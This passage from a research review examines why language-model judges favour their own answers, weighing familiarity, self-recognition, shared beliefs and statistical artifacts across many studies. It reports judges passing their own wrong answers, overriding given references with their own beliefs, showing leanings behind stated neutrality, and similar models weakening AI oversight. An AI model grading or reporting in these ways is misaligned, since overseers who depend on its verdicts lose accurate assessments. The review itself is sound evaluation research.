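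Since the rewrites largely kept the meaning, wording appears to account for more than half of the measured bias in Llama 3.1 8B and about a third in Qwen 2.5 7B. The rest could come from content, including any position the answers take. But the experiment can't separate familiarity from self-recognition, because rewriting a judge's text makes it less predictable to the judge and also removes the habits by which the judge might recognize the text as its own.

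Chen and colleagues also tested whether models trained on the same data would favor themselves less. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on UltraChat, a collection of 200,000 conversations. Llama's self-preference score fell from 10.5 to 2.1 points and Qwen's from 2.1 to 1.1. The starting scores apparently come from the models before any such training. The versions that Meta and Alibaba had trained on their own data scored 6.1 and 7.6. Two models trained on the same conversations will write more alike, so neither model's own answers will be much more familiar to it than the other's. The models may also come to give the same answers, and that agreement would lower the scores too.

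### A taste that models share

If familiarity matters more than authorship, judges should also favor text by other models that write like them. In *AI–AI bias*, the source of the data Żatuchin reanalyzed, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) asked people and the five models to choose between human and model-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 research papers and 250 films. On average, the models chose the product with GPT-4's description 89% of the time, and the human raters 36%. The gap was smaller for papers (78% and 61%) and films (70% and 58%). Only six people rated each set, so the human figures are rough.

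In Żatuchin's additive model, the own-text premium γ is the average for judges assessing their own text minus the average for judges assessing other models' text. For products, these averages were 0.788 and 0.775, so the premium was 0.013. The premium was −0.010 for papers and 0.054 for films, and the combined figure of 0.019 is the mean of all three.

To test whether the 0.019 premium could be due to chance, he reassigned which judge counted as "self" for each writer in all 120 possible ways. Seventeen of the assignments gave a premium at least as large, so p = 0.14. The design had an 80% chance of detecting a premium of 0.034 and a 97% chance of detecting one of 0.05. The result therefore makes a large own-model preference unlikely in this task but provides little evidence about a small one. The judges' shared taste was a much larger effect, with each of the five choosing GPT-4's product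 descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time.

Żatuchin discloses that he runs Rankfor.AI, a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and that the question bears on its business. If models share the same preferences, a company can write a single text that appeals to all of them. Anyone can recompute his figures from Laurito and colleagues' public data. The five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen 2.5 72B) date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models may behave differently. In the 2026 medical study by Ansari and colleagues, seven of the eight judges still favored their own answers when the researchers removed the grading criteria. Unlike product descriptions, medical answers can also disagree about what a patient should do.

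The result is hard to explain by self-recognition, but familiarity doesn't fully explain it either. If judges favor predictable text, and their own text is the most predictable to them, they should favor it at least slightly over other models' text. Perhaps the five models wrote so similarly that the difference in predictability was too small to matter. Or the judges may have favored something else in model prose, such as completeness or a confident tone. Żatuchin did not measure perplexity, so his analysis can't distinguish between these explanations.

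### When a model's own passage states its own belief

The much larger premium of 0.148 came from data in *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models factual questions, each with a Wikipedia passage and a model-written one. They kept only questions where exactly one passage led to the right answer. The models relied heavily on the model-written passage even when it was wrong. On one set of questions that GPT-4 got right only with the Wikipedia passage, it answered 17.7% correctly when given both. Most of the models relied most on passages they had written themselves.

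Żatuchin attributes the preference to agreement, because a passage that a model writes from memory also expresses the model's beliefs. He argues that both descriptions in Laurito and colleagues' study drew on the same facts. This is true of the products and papers, but the models wrote the film summaries from memory, given only a title and a year. Films also had the largest premium of the three sets (0.054), which fits his explanation, but the film data were noisy and the premium could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

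Tan and colleagues had already tested whether agreement explained their result, and their evidence suggests it did not. They asked each model the question without any passages, then kept only the cases where its answer differed from the answers in both the model-written and the retrieved passage. They measured the lean toward model-written passages as (g − r)/(g + r), where g is the share of final answers that matched the model-written passage and r is the share that matched the retrieved one. For GPT-3.5 reading its own passages, the lean was 0.66 in the full data and 0.68 in the filtered data. For Llama 2 13B, it was 0.60 and 0.58.

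These figures measure the lean toward model-written text in general, but in the same data models lean further toward their own passages. Across GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B, each reading its own passages and the other's, this extra lean was about 0.13 before the filter and 0.12 after it. On a second set of questions, it was about 0.11 both times. If agreement with the stated answer had produced the extra lean, the filter should have removed most of it. Agreement could still play a part, because a passage can match a model's beliefs in other details, and a model may answer differently when asked briefly than when writing at length. Even so, agreement explains the Tan result less convincingly than Żatuchin suggests.

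Tan and colleagues found two other causes. Model-written passages shared more words with the question, and they were complete, whereas the Wikipedia passages were often cut off mid-thought. When they cut the model-written passages at a similar length, Llama 2 13B's lean fell from 0.61 to 0.26. A passage that directly answers the question is easier to use, even if its wording is unfamiliar.

### Self-preference that perplexity does not explain

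The main objection to the familiarity account is that Pombal and colleagues still found self-preference among the most predictable outputs, though it was substantial only for code. Unlike with an essay, a judge can find every line of a program predictable and still miss a bug.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much familiarity might explain a related bias, in which judges favor answers from other models in their own family. No judge graded its own answers. The average log probability per token was −0.69 for answers from the judge's family and −1.38 for the rest, which correspond to perplexities of about 2 and 4. With quality, length and general similarity of style held constant, a judge's odds of favoring an answer were about 35% higher if it came from the judge's family. When predictability was also held constant, the figure fell to about 12%.

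Predictability accounts for 61% of the family effect in Awuni and colleagues' statistical model, but they caution that this does not show that predictability causes the effect. Models in the same family share training data, so they may agree on the answer as well as the phrasing, and both would make the text more predictable. The remaining 39% was statistically significant, but some of it may reflect familiarity later in the text, because the researchers measured predictability only on the first 400 characters of each answer.

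Other evidence suggests that perplexity explains only part of judges' behavior. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), judges compared answers in different languages. The correlation between their preferences and the difference in perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4, which corresponds to 9% to 16% of the variation. At equal perplexity, the judges still leaned toward English. Chae and colleagues point out that familiarity can't explain why a judge changes its score when only the author label changes, because the wording stays the same. This argument doesn't apply to blind judges, which see no label.

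A more direct test would give a judge several paraphrases of a memo supporting the traffic charge, each with a different perplexity, along with several memos opposing it. If familiar wording determines the verdict, the judge should choose the most predictable text, even when it opposes the charge. If the judge keeps choosing memos that support the charge at every level of perplexity, familiar wording is not the main reason.

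## The view that judges favor answers they already believe

A judge that kept choosing memos that favor the traffic charge, whatever their wording, would be responding to their position. That alone could produce self-preference, because judges usually agree with their own answers. To test this explanation, an experimenter has to keep the author the same and change only what the answer claims.

The strongest evidence comes from factual questions, where the experimenter can ask the judge for its own answer beforehand and tell when a verdict is wrong. There is much less evidence on questions of opinion and policy.

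### Grading against a false reference

Lee and colleagues took about 3,450 short questions from four existing collections and gave each one a second, false reference answer. One question asks who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*. The original reference is Shere Khan, and the replacement was Bing Russell, an American actor. GPT-4o then wrote a sentence stating each answer. In each trial, a judge saw the question, one reference and one sentence, and had to mark the sentence correct or incorrect according to that reference. This gives four pairings, with these correct verdicts:

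| | Sentence says Shere Khan | Sentence says Bing Russell |
|---|---|---|
| **Reference says Shere Khan** | Correct | Incorrect |
| **Reference says Bing Russell** | Incorrect | Correct |

A judge that follows the reference gets all four right, even if it knows that the actor has nothing to do with the story. The researchers averaged each judge's accuracy over the two pairings in a row, then subtracted one row from the other:

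gap = ACC(original reference) − ACC(false reference)

A gap of zero means the judge follows both references equally well. Authorship can't create a gap, because the judge grades the same two sentences in both rows and GPT-4o wrote both.

The researchers used two main kinds of false reference. In a random swap, the replacement was another answer of the same type from the same collection. For example, one swap named an actor as Mowgli's enemy. In a plausible swap, GPT-5 supplied a wrong but believable answer, such as the claim that Iceland is made up of a series of glaciers rather than volcanoes. The researchers kept only the plausible replacements that all thirteen judges considered wrong.

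On SciQ, a collection of science questions, random swaps cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 98.5% to 49.8%, and plausible swaps cut it from 99.1% to 77.1%. GPT-5's accuracy hardly changed, falling from 97.6% to 95.3% under random swaps. Accuracy fell less on PopQA, where many questions ask who someone is or who did something, but GPT-4o still dropped from 98.0% to 70.9%.

The separate results for each pairing show that the judges weren't guessing, even though their accuracy was near 50%. This table gives, for some of the judges, the share of SciQ sentences each accepted after a random swap. A judge following the reference would accept 100% in the first column and 0% in the second.

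| Judge | Accepted the false answer, which matches the reference | Accepted the original answer, which contradicts the reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 8.2% |
| Qwen 3 30B, reasoning version | 94.4% | 25.4% |
| Qwen 3 4B, reasoning version | 92.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 47.1% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.3% | 57.9% |
| Qwen 3 30B | 14.7% | 16.1% |
| GPT-4o | 14.0% | 14.5% |

Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B accepted the original answer more often than the answer that matched the reference they were given, which is a clear case of stance agreement. GPT-4o instead rejected about 86% of the sentences from both kinds of answer, as if a sentence had to agree with both the reference and the model's own knowledge to pass. It was rejecting claims that conflicted with its knowledge rather than favoring claims that matched it. In a pairwise comparison, the two behaviors could produce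 the same verdict, because a judge that rejects one answer is left with the other.

GPT-4o's result is also hard to explain by self-recognition. It had written every sentence it rejected, so a preference for its own text should have made it more lenient.

Familiarity is harder to dismiss as an explanation. A sentence naming Bing Russell as Mowgli's enemy is very unpredictable, so a judge that gives unpredictable text lower scores would mark it down. But the false reference is in the prompt, which makes the name easier to predict when it appears again in the answer. Measuring the answer's perplexity with the reference in the prompt would help show how much of the effect familiarity could explain.

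### How strongly the judge believes otherwise

If belief drives the rejections, the gap should grow with the strength of the belief. Two further comparisons suggest that it does. Lee and colleagues replaced people's names with either very famous or very obscure ones. Naming Dwayne Johnson as the actor who played the Elephant Man conflicts more sharply with a judge's beliefs than naming an obscure actor, and every judge had a larger gap with the famous names. They also sorted questions by how quickly the answer changes. Gaps were small for fast-changing facts, about which a model is less likely to have firm beliefs, and larger for facts that never change.

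In the most important control, the researchers replaced the original reference with the judge's own answer, using only questions where the two differed. For GPT-4o, this was 327 of the 1,000 questions from NQ-Open, a collection of general-knowledge questions. The gap nearly vanished. Judges can evidently grade against a replaced reference when it matches their own answer, so the earlier failures did not come from confusion about the task.

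The control shows that swapping a reference does no harm by itself, but it is weak evidence of what happens when a judge is confident and wrong. On these questions, the original reference contradicts the judge. If belief alone settled the verdict, judges should have done badly with the original reference and well with the replacement, making the gap negative. Instead they did about equally well with both. One likely reason is that the judge was unsure on these questions, or that the two answers nearly agree. For example, one question asks for a word that means the separation of church and state. The reference is "separationism" and GPT-4o's answer was "secularism", a belief that a judge can easily put aside.

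### Telling the judge to follow the reference

Lee and colleagues tried four changes to the prompt, all with GPT-4o. The figures are its accuracy gaps in percentage points, so lower is better:

| Prompt | SciQ, random swap | SciQ, plausible swap | PopQA, random swap | PopQA, plausible swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 | 27.1 | 10.9 |
| Instruction to use only the reference | 34.1 | 20.2 | 18.5 | 10.4 |
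| Worked examples with swapped references | 49.2 | 26.6 | 25.9 | 12.4 |
| Reasoning before the verdict | 66.2 | 17.8 | 15.7 | 2.3 |
| Majority vote over several reasoned verdicts | 65.4 | 11.8 | 16.7 | 2.0 |

The explicit instruction helped somewhat in every test but never solved the problem. Worked examples did little, and they made the problem worse on plausible swaps. Reasoning reduced the gap on all the plausible swaps but widened it to 66 points on the random SciQ swaps. The researchers read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a correct verdict into an incorrect one, and in all 50 the judge cited its own knowledge against the reference. Because they selected only cases where the verdict had flipped, the sample shows how these errors happen but can't show how common they are.

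Larger models were not reliably better either. Qwen 2.5 32B had a larger gap on NQ-Open than the 7B version. Training a model to reason, rather than asking it to, seems to have helped more. The ordinary Qwen 3 30B lost 49.3 points on SciQ under random swaps and its reasoning version lost 13.8, although the small 4B reasoning model still lost 40.0. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any collection, which doesn't fit Lee and colleagues' description of all their judges as substantially vulnerable.

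Newer models may still be swayed by their own beliefs in harder cases. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, told GPT-5.2 to answer questions using only a passage they supplied. Its accuracy was about 31 points lower when the passage made an implausible claim that contradicted the model's belief than when the passage agreed with that belief. The study tested answering rather than judging, but a judge with a reference needs much the same ability to put its own knowledge aside.

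The judge in that study was GPT-4o, which graded 50 answers alongside human annotators. Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect) was 0.79 between GPT-4o and the humans and 0.90 between the humans. In one case, the passage said that people can treat a toothache at home and recommended motor oil and sandpaper. The reference answer was "yes". GPT-4o failed an answer that repeated the passage, on the grounds that the advice was wrong and dangerous. Most people would want that objection outside an experiment, and it may come as much from safety training as from belief.

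### Judges that make the same mistakes

Without a reference answer, a judge must rely mostly on its own view of what is right. When that view is mistaken, the judge will pass any answer that contains the same mistake. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested whether this affects the scores judges give to other models.

They needed a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are. Raw agreement won't do, because two very accurate models agree most of the time simply by both being right. Their measure, CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement), corrects for this on multiple-choice questions:

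κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

The observed agreement, c_obs, is the chance that the two models pick the same option if each picks at random according to its own probabilities. For one question this is Σ p₁(o)·p₂(o), summed over the options o, and c_obs is the average over all questions. The expected agreement, c_exp, is what two models of the same accuracy would reach if their mistakes were unrelated. If p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities they give to the correct option, and every question has k options, then

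c_exp = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂)/(k − 1)

Suppose two models each give the correct option an average probability of 0.6, on questions with five options. By chance, they would both be right 36% of the time and choose the same wrong option 4% of the time, so their expected agreement, c_exp, is 0.40. If they actually agree 70% of the time, κ = (0.70 − 0.40)/0.60 = 0.5. A value of 0 means their mistakes overlap no more than chance predicts, and 1 is the maximum. Two models that choose different wrong options count as disagreeing, whereas an older measure, error consistency, ignores the difference between wrong options.

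Nine judges graded 39 models on 8,707 difficult questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Each model answered every question twice, once with multiple-choice options and once in free text. The multiple-choice answers were used to measure the model's accuracy and its similarity to the judge, called CAPA. The judge saw only the free-text answer and marked it right or wrong without an answer key. Across models, the share of answers a judge marked right correlated with CAPA at 0.84 on average.

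Much of that correlation reflects accuracy, since good models resemble good judges and also deserve good marks. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65 and still significant for all nine judges. That corresponds to 12% to 42% of the variation that accuracy doesn't account for. For example, Qwen 2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen 2.5 7B's answers right and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

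Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias and compare it to interviewers who favor candidates like themselves. But a judge that passes whatever it agrees with can produce the same result without being attracted to similar models or knowing who wrote the answers. For example, two models might each answer 50 of 100 questions correctly, while the judge shares 30 of the first model's mistakes and 10 of the second's. If the judge agrees equally often with the two models' correct answers, the first model scores 20 points higher. A model grading its own answers is the extreme case, because it shares nearly all of its own mistakes.

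Like most correlations between whole models, this one could have other explanations. Models that make similar mistakes often come from the same developer and write alike, so part of the effect could come from familiar wording. But the judges were deciding whether an answer to a technical question was right, which leaves less room for style to matter than choosing between two essays does. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. A judge from a different developer may therefore be less independent than it seems, even though it never grades its own work.

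### Passing one's own wrong answers

If judges pass answers they already believe, they should be especially lenient with their own errors, which they have already made once. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on questions about medical images. Six models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters answered questions from five collections. Each model then checked all the wrong answers, its own and the other five models', with no indication of which model had written each one. This produced 122,364 verdicts, and every acceptance was a mistake because all the answers were wrong.

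Some models accept nearly every answer, and some produce errors that any checker would struggle to catch. To account for this, Jin and colleagues fitted a statistical model with separate terms for the checker, the writer and the collection, plus a term for cases where the checker was also the writer. That last term was positive for all six models, and the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high when it was the checker's own. A checker that accepts half of other models' errors would accept about 70% of its own at the low end of that range and about 90% at the high end.

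The researchers then ran a second test to see whether this was more than ordinary self-preference, which would favor a model's correct answers just as much as its wrong ones. They used 1,200 answers, half of them correct. Checkers accepted their own wrong answers about 17.6 percentage points more often than other models' wrong answers. For correct answers, the difference was about 10.5 points. Self-preference was therefore 7.1 points stronger for wrong answers, with a 95% interval from 2.2 to 12.0.

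The difference behind that average varied widely between models. It was 26 points for Gemma 4 and −7 for Phi-4, and no single model's result was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing six models. The finding that models favor their own errors is solid, but the claim that they favor errors more than correct answers rests on a pooled figure that one model strongly influences.

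The belief explanation predicts that self-preference will be small on correct answers and larger on wrong ones. A checker that knows the right answer will accept it as readily from another model as from itself. Other models' errors mostly contradict what the checker believes, but its own errors don't. Some self-preference on correct answers should remain, because other models will have been right on some questions that the checker got wrong, and it will tend to reject those answers.

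In a further test, Jin and colleagues checked whether the models still held their mistaken answers. They asked the models 1,503 questions that the models had previously answered wrongly, in a new conversation and without showing the earlier answer. The models got only 8.3% right, and in 75.7% of cases they repeated the error or gave an answer compatible with it. So a model's wrong answer is usually not a slip that asking again would fix.

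This also explains why one precaution made checkers accept more wrong answers. The checker solves the problem itself, without seeing the answer under review, and then compares the two answers. The share of wrong answers accepted rose from 68–76%, depending on the collection, to 83–95%. Under this method, the verdict depends entirely on whether the answer matches the checker's own, and the checker had usually made the same mistake.

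Jin and colleagues had more success with a method that turns the disagreement between two candidate answers into a narrow question about the image, such as which side a finding is on. The model answers that question without seeing either candidate, and a later step matches the observation to the answers. The rate of wrong acceptances averaged 39.5% with this method, against 58.9% for the best alternative. Accuracy, with correct and incorrect answers weighted equally, rose only from 57.8% to 61.2%, so the checkers were still poor.

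They don't settle what causes the leniency, but mention answer style and shared blind spots as possibilities. Some of the other models' wrong answers presumably make the same error as the checker's own. If checkers accept those answers as readily as their own, belief explains the leniency. If they still favor their own wording of the same error, authorship or style must be contributing.

When models use such verdicts to correct themselves, the errors tend to remain. Over five rounds of answering and checking, between 67% and 96% of initially wrong answers ended up wrong and accepted, depending on the collection, and the models corrected fewer than 6%.

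### Questions that divide people

A policy question usually has no wrong answer for the judge to pass. Radharapu and colleagues built a benchmark of about 900 such questions from ten datasets. It covers moral dilemmas, political controversies, social norms, matters of taste, unsolved scientific questions, and ambiguous cases of causation and inference. When they filtered a dataset by human votes, they generally dropped any question on which more than 70% of people had chosen the same answer.

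Five models, all from 2024 or earlier, first answered the questions themselves, with a neutral reply as one of the options. They then judged arguments of up to 100 words for each side. The judge, the writer of both arguments and the critic that kept each side from conceding were all copies of one model, so authorship could not favor either side. The judges compared the two arguments directly, scored them one at a time, or judged a three-round debate between them. These are the shares of neutral verdicts on 100 topics from ProCon, a website about public controversies:

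| Model | Own answer neutral | Tie when comparing two arguments | Equal scores when scoring separately | Tie after a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94% | 18.3% | 22.7% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 90% | 1.3% | 18.3% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94% | 0.3% | 31.7% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 0.3% | 26.0% | 64% |
| Mistral 7B | 99% | 13.0% | 30.3% | 37.5% |

A model that declines to take a side when asked will usually take one when it judges. Radharapu and colleagues read this as a sign that the models' neutrality in their answers is partly a facade. Their examples include favoring the option that saves more lives in a moral dilemma and answering "no" when the scientific evidence is mixed.

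A judge picking a side is weaker evidence of stance agreement than a judge picking the side it states when asked. Radharapu and colleagues compare how often models stay neutral when answering and when judging, but not whether a judge's choices match its own answers. That comparison would be impossible for most of the ProCon topics, because the models gave no position on them.

Judges can also choose an argument for reasons unrelated to its position. When asked whether people should become vegetarian, GPT-4o called it a personal decision. As a judge, it chose the argument in favor all three times and praised its use of sources each time. That argument cited the American Dietetic Association and the United Nations, while the argument against cited no sources, so a judge with no view on vegetarianism could have reached the same verdict. When judges scored the arguments one at a time, the winner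 led by an average of only 1.13 points on a ten-point scale, so small differences in quality could decide many of these contests.

The order of the answers may also explain some of the missing ties. In the direct comparisons, the researchers put the "yes" side first for half of the questions and second for the rest. This prevents a bias toward the first answer from favoring "yes" overall, but a judge that always picked the first answer would still never declare a tie.

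The most informative test of whether a judge favors a position was a small one, in which GPT-4o judged answers such as "yes" and "no" without any supporting argument. With nothing else to judge, a preference for one position should show. On the ProCon topics, GPT-4o declared a tie 98.3% of the time, compared with 18.3% when it read full arguments. The tie rate without arguments was 99.0% on matters of taste, 32.1% on ambiguous questions about what caused an event, and 7.3% on questions about which of two explanations fits a short story.

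GPT-4o readily favored one side on inference questions, but almost never did on policy questions unless it had arguments to compare. It may have rated the one-word policy answers too poorly to rank them. When it scored them separately, 584 of 600 got the lowest possible score, and a short reply suits a question about a story better than one about immigration. Still, the result does not support the idea that GPT-4o already had firm policy positions. The arguments affected its choices, either through their quality or by bringing out a leaning that the one-word answers did not.

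### Beliefs, opinions and reward models

A judge's bias toward facts it believes has to be measured differently from its bias toward opinions it holds. If a judge prefers an answer because it believes it, and the answer is true, the judge has graded correctly. The bias is visible only when the belief is false or the judge has been told to grade on something else. No fact can show a judge's opinion to be wrong, so the experimenter has to pair equally good cases for opposite positions, show that the judge favors one side across many pairs, and show that the judge takes that side when asked.

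Sun and colleagues count an answer as a model's belief only if the model gives it under several wordings of the question and rejects the alternative. They warn that a model asked a single yes-or-no question tends to agree with whatever the questioner suggests. A model's opinions may often fail this test. In Radharapu and colleagues' study, GPT-4o was neutral on 85% of a set of questions with conflicting evidence online when the prompt offered neutrality as an option, and on 31% when it did not.

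Policy questions can involve disagreements about both facts and values. Whether a charge on drivers reduces congestion is largely a question of fact, but whether the reduction justifies charging people who have to drive is largely a question of values. A judge that picks the memo supporting the charge may share the values behind it, or may only accept its forecast. Comparing two memos with the same forecasts but different recommendations would isolate the effect of values. The evidence from false references and shared mistakes applies most directly to disagreements about forecasts.

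Reward models make it easier to separate self-preference from agreement with a stance, because they only assign scores and have no answers of their own to prefer. If a reward model consistently scores arguments for one side of a policy question above equally good arguments for the other, self-preference describes the pattern poorly. However, developers usually build a reward model from a language model that can write, and it may retain that model's sensitivity to familiar wording. It also learns from choices made by people or judges, so its leaning may come from them.

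The five studies in this section tested language models that write their verdicts. None tested a separate reward model on matched political arguments, and the usual benchmarks are unlikely to fill that gap. Radharapu and colleagues point out that tests of judges and reward models treat the majority's preference as the right answer. A reward model that leans the same way as most annotators would get a perfect score.

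## The view that most measured self-preference is an artifact

Some researchers argue that the raw figures greatly overstate how much judges favor their own answers, because judges often pick their own answers when those are better, or choose more or less at random when a question is too hard for them. That would leave much less to explain by recognition, familiar wording or shared beliefs.

### When the judge's answer is better

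Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, accounted for answer quality by using questions with checkable answers. (They are a different group from the Chen and colleagues who devised the DBG score.) Eleven judges from the Qwen 2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families answered 500 math problems from MATH500, 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and the programming tasks in MBPP+. Each judge then compared its answers with those of the same seven opponents, from a one-billion-parameter Llama model to GPT-4o. It judged every pair in both orders and could declare a tie.

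The informative cases are those where only one of the two answers is right. For each opponent, the researchers defined

harmful rate = (cases where the judge was wrong, the opponent was right, and the judge picked itself) / (cases where the judge was wrong and the opponent was right)

and then averaged over the seven opponents. They also calculated how often a judge was right when it picked itself.

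Most of the strong judges' self-preference was legitimate. When Qwen 2.5 72B picked its own math answer and only one of the two answers was correct, its own was correct 97.3% of the time. Models that solved more problems were also more accurate judges, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 on the three tests.

However, when the strong judges were wrong, they were more likely than weak ones to choose their own answers. Qwen 2.5 72B had a harmful rate of 86.2% on MATH500 and 73.5% on MMLU, although it picked its own answer in only 55.2% and 52.5% of all comparisons. The 7B version had harmful rates of 56.9% and 63.6%. The trend was weaker for code.

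The 86.2% gives every opponent equal weight, even though a model as strong as Qwen 2.5 72B rarely loses a math problem to a weak opponent. It chose itself every time against five of the seven opponents, but only 53.3% of the time against GPT-4o and 50.0% against Mistral Small. The harmful rates also seem to be calculated differently from the overall rates. Qwen 2.5 3B picked itself over GPT-4o on 1.2% of the 500 math problems, or six problems, yet its harmful rate against GPT-4o is 36.3%, a percentage that no count of six or fewer can give. The two calculations probably treat ties differently, so the contrast between 86.2% and 55.2% is only approximate.

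On MMLU, the harmful rate of Qwen 2.5 72B varied widely by opponent, from 20.7% against GPT-4o to 88.2% against GPT-3.5 and 100% against the smallest Llama. The rate would be less likely to vary this much if the judge simply favored its own text. A small model that gets a hard question right may have guessed or explained its answer badly, and a judge that cannot work out the answer itself may rely on the explanation.

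Chen and colleagues also found that reasoning before the verdict lowered the harmful rate for all five judges they tried, on all three tests. For Qwen 2.5 32B, the rate fell from 71.0% to 56.2% on MATH500, from 76.0% to 57.1% on MMLU and from 50.2% to 30.1% on MBPP+. Versions of these models that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length usually had even lower rates, with the Qwen 32B version at 34.6%, 55.9% and 5.4%. Comparing the same model with and without reasoning is cleaner, though, because the DeepSeek versions are separate models that judged their own answers and failed different questions.

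### When the judge could not answer the question

Checking which answer is right removes the first confound but makes the second worse. The harmful rate uses only questions that the judge got wrong. A judge that could not solve a problem may also be unable to tell a right solution from a wrong one, and if it guesses, it will pick its own wrong answer half the time without favoring itself. Strong models fail mainly on the hardest questions, so this may affect them most.

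Roytburg and colleagues built their study around this objection. They reran four earlier sets of experiments, including Chen and colleagues', and recorded the probability a judge gave to each answer rather than just its verdict. Let A be the share of questions on which the judge's answer is the better one. Let l be the average probability it gives its own answer when that answer is better, and h the average when it is worse. Its overall preference for itself is A·l + (1 − A)·h. An ideal judge would score A, so the bias is the difference:

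Bias = (1 − A)·h − A·(1 − l)

They call the first term unearned credit and the second unrecognized merit. Suppose a judge's answer is better on 70% of questions, and the judge gives its own answer a probability of 0.8 when that answer is better and 0.5 when it is worse. Its unearned credit is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 and its unrecognized merit is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. The total bias is only 0.01, because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel. Roytburg and colleagues therefore study h by itself.

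To find out how much of h is favoritism, they use proxy answers. Take a question that the judge got wrong and an opponent got right. The judge first compares its own wrong answer with the opponent's right one. Then it compares another model's wrong answer with the same right answer. The question is equally hard both times, but in the second comparison the judge has no answer of its own to favor. The difference for one question is

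Δ = (probability the judge gives its own wrong answer) − (probability it gives the proxy's wrong answer)

If several other models also got the question wrong, the researchers average over those models. They then run a paired t-test, which divides the mean of Δ across all questions by its standard error. The null hypothesis is that the mean is zero or less, meaning the judge treats its own wrong answers no better than other models' wrong answers.

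Llama 3.3 70B's results on MMLU show how the correction works. As a judge, the model gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 65.4%. This was 23.3 points higher than the control, so it gave the proxies' wrong answers about 42.1%. Almost two thirds of the apparent self-preference therefore also appeared when it graded the proxies' answers. The remaining 23.3 points are still a large effect (p < 0.0001, 58 cases).

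This table shows how much the results vary. The control column is the first figure minus the remainder.

| Judge and test | Own inferior answer | Proxy's inferior answer (control) | Remainder | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 | 58 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 | 210 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, MATH500 | 54.1% | 34.1% | 20.0 | 20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MATH500 | 21.4% | 25.2% | −3.8 | 50 |
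| Gemma 2 9B, AlpacaEval | 43.5% | 20.6% | 22.9 | 324 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B, AlpacaEval | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 | 1,476 |
| GPT-4, XSUM summaries | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 | 104 |

The smallest Qwen model is the clearest case of an artifact. It had by far the highest DBG score, but it was guessing, since it gave about 50% to any inferior answer, whoever wrote it.

### How much survives the control

Roytburg and colleagues conclude that 10.4% of the self-preference measured over 37,448 pairs exceeded the control. They tested older models, mostly Qwen 2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2.

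The 10.4% is an average across judges, and self-preference seems to be absent in many of them and substantial in a few. Averaging the percentage reductions in the results table for each combination of judge and test, without the four rows on news summaries, reproduces the figure. In that average, a judge that favored its own wrong answers less than the proxies' counts as a reduction of more than 100%, which offsets judges that still favored themselves. In the 33 combinations with a positive remainder, about 22% of the original figure remained on average. Selecting only those combinations overstates the effect somewhat, since some are positive by chance, but 28 of the 54 combinations kept a statistically significant remainder.

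On MATH500, seven of the 11 judges had a remainder of zero or below, but this is weaker evidence because the judges got few problems wrong, leaving between 20 and 144 cases. Qwen 2.5 7B had a remainder of 9.4 points, which narrowly missed significance. On MMLU, seven of the 11 judges kept a significant remainder. In the Qwen 2.5 family, it rose with model size, from 2.8 points for the 3B model to 10.3, 12.9, 17.1 and finally 19.3 for the 72B. The control therefore lowers the figures, but in this family at least, stronger judges still favor their own errors more.

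The same control also removes the evidence in Panickssery and colleagues' summarization result that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 favored their own inferior summaries. When its own summary was the worse of the two, GPT-4 gave it 17.8 points less than a proxy's inferior summary on CNN/DailyMail and 22.8 points less on XSUM. GPT-3.5 had similar deficits of 22.2 and 19.8 points. These deficits probably don't mean that the models dislike their own writing. The proxies for GPT-4 came from newer models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B. The control only requires that a proxy lose to the same opponent, so a newer model's losing summary may still be better than GPT-4's.

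This is a general weakness of the method when answers are not simply right or wrong. Roytburg and colleagues checked that judges and their proxies had similar overall win rates and found a correlation of 0.85. That makes a large mismatch in ability less likely but doesn't rule out mismatches on particular questions.

They attribute most of the lost self-preference to uncertainty. As evidence, they calculated the entropy of the judges' votes, which is highest when a judge gives each answer 50% and zero when it is certain. Across experiments, a judge's entropy when grading itself correlated at 0.85 with its entropy when grading a proxy. This shows that some questions leave a judge unsure whoever wrote the answer. It is little evidence about favoritism, though, because entropy doesn't measure which answer the judge favors. A judge that gives its own wrong answer 80% and a proxy's wrong answer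 20% has reversed its verdict, but its entropy is 0.72 bits both times.

### Holding the wrong answer fixed

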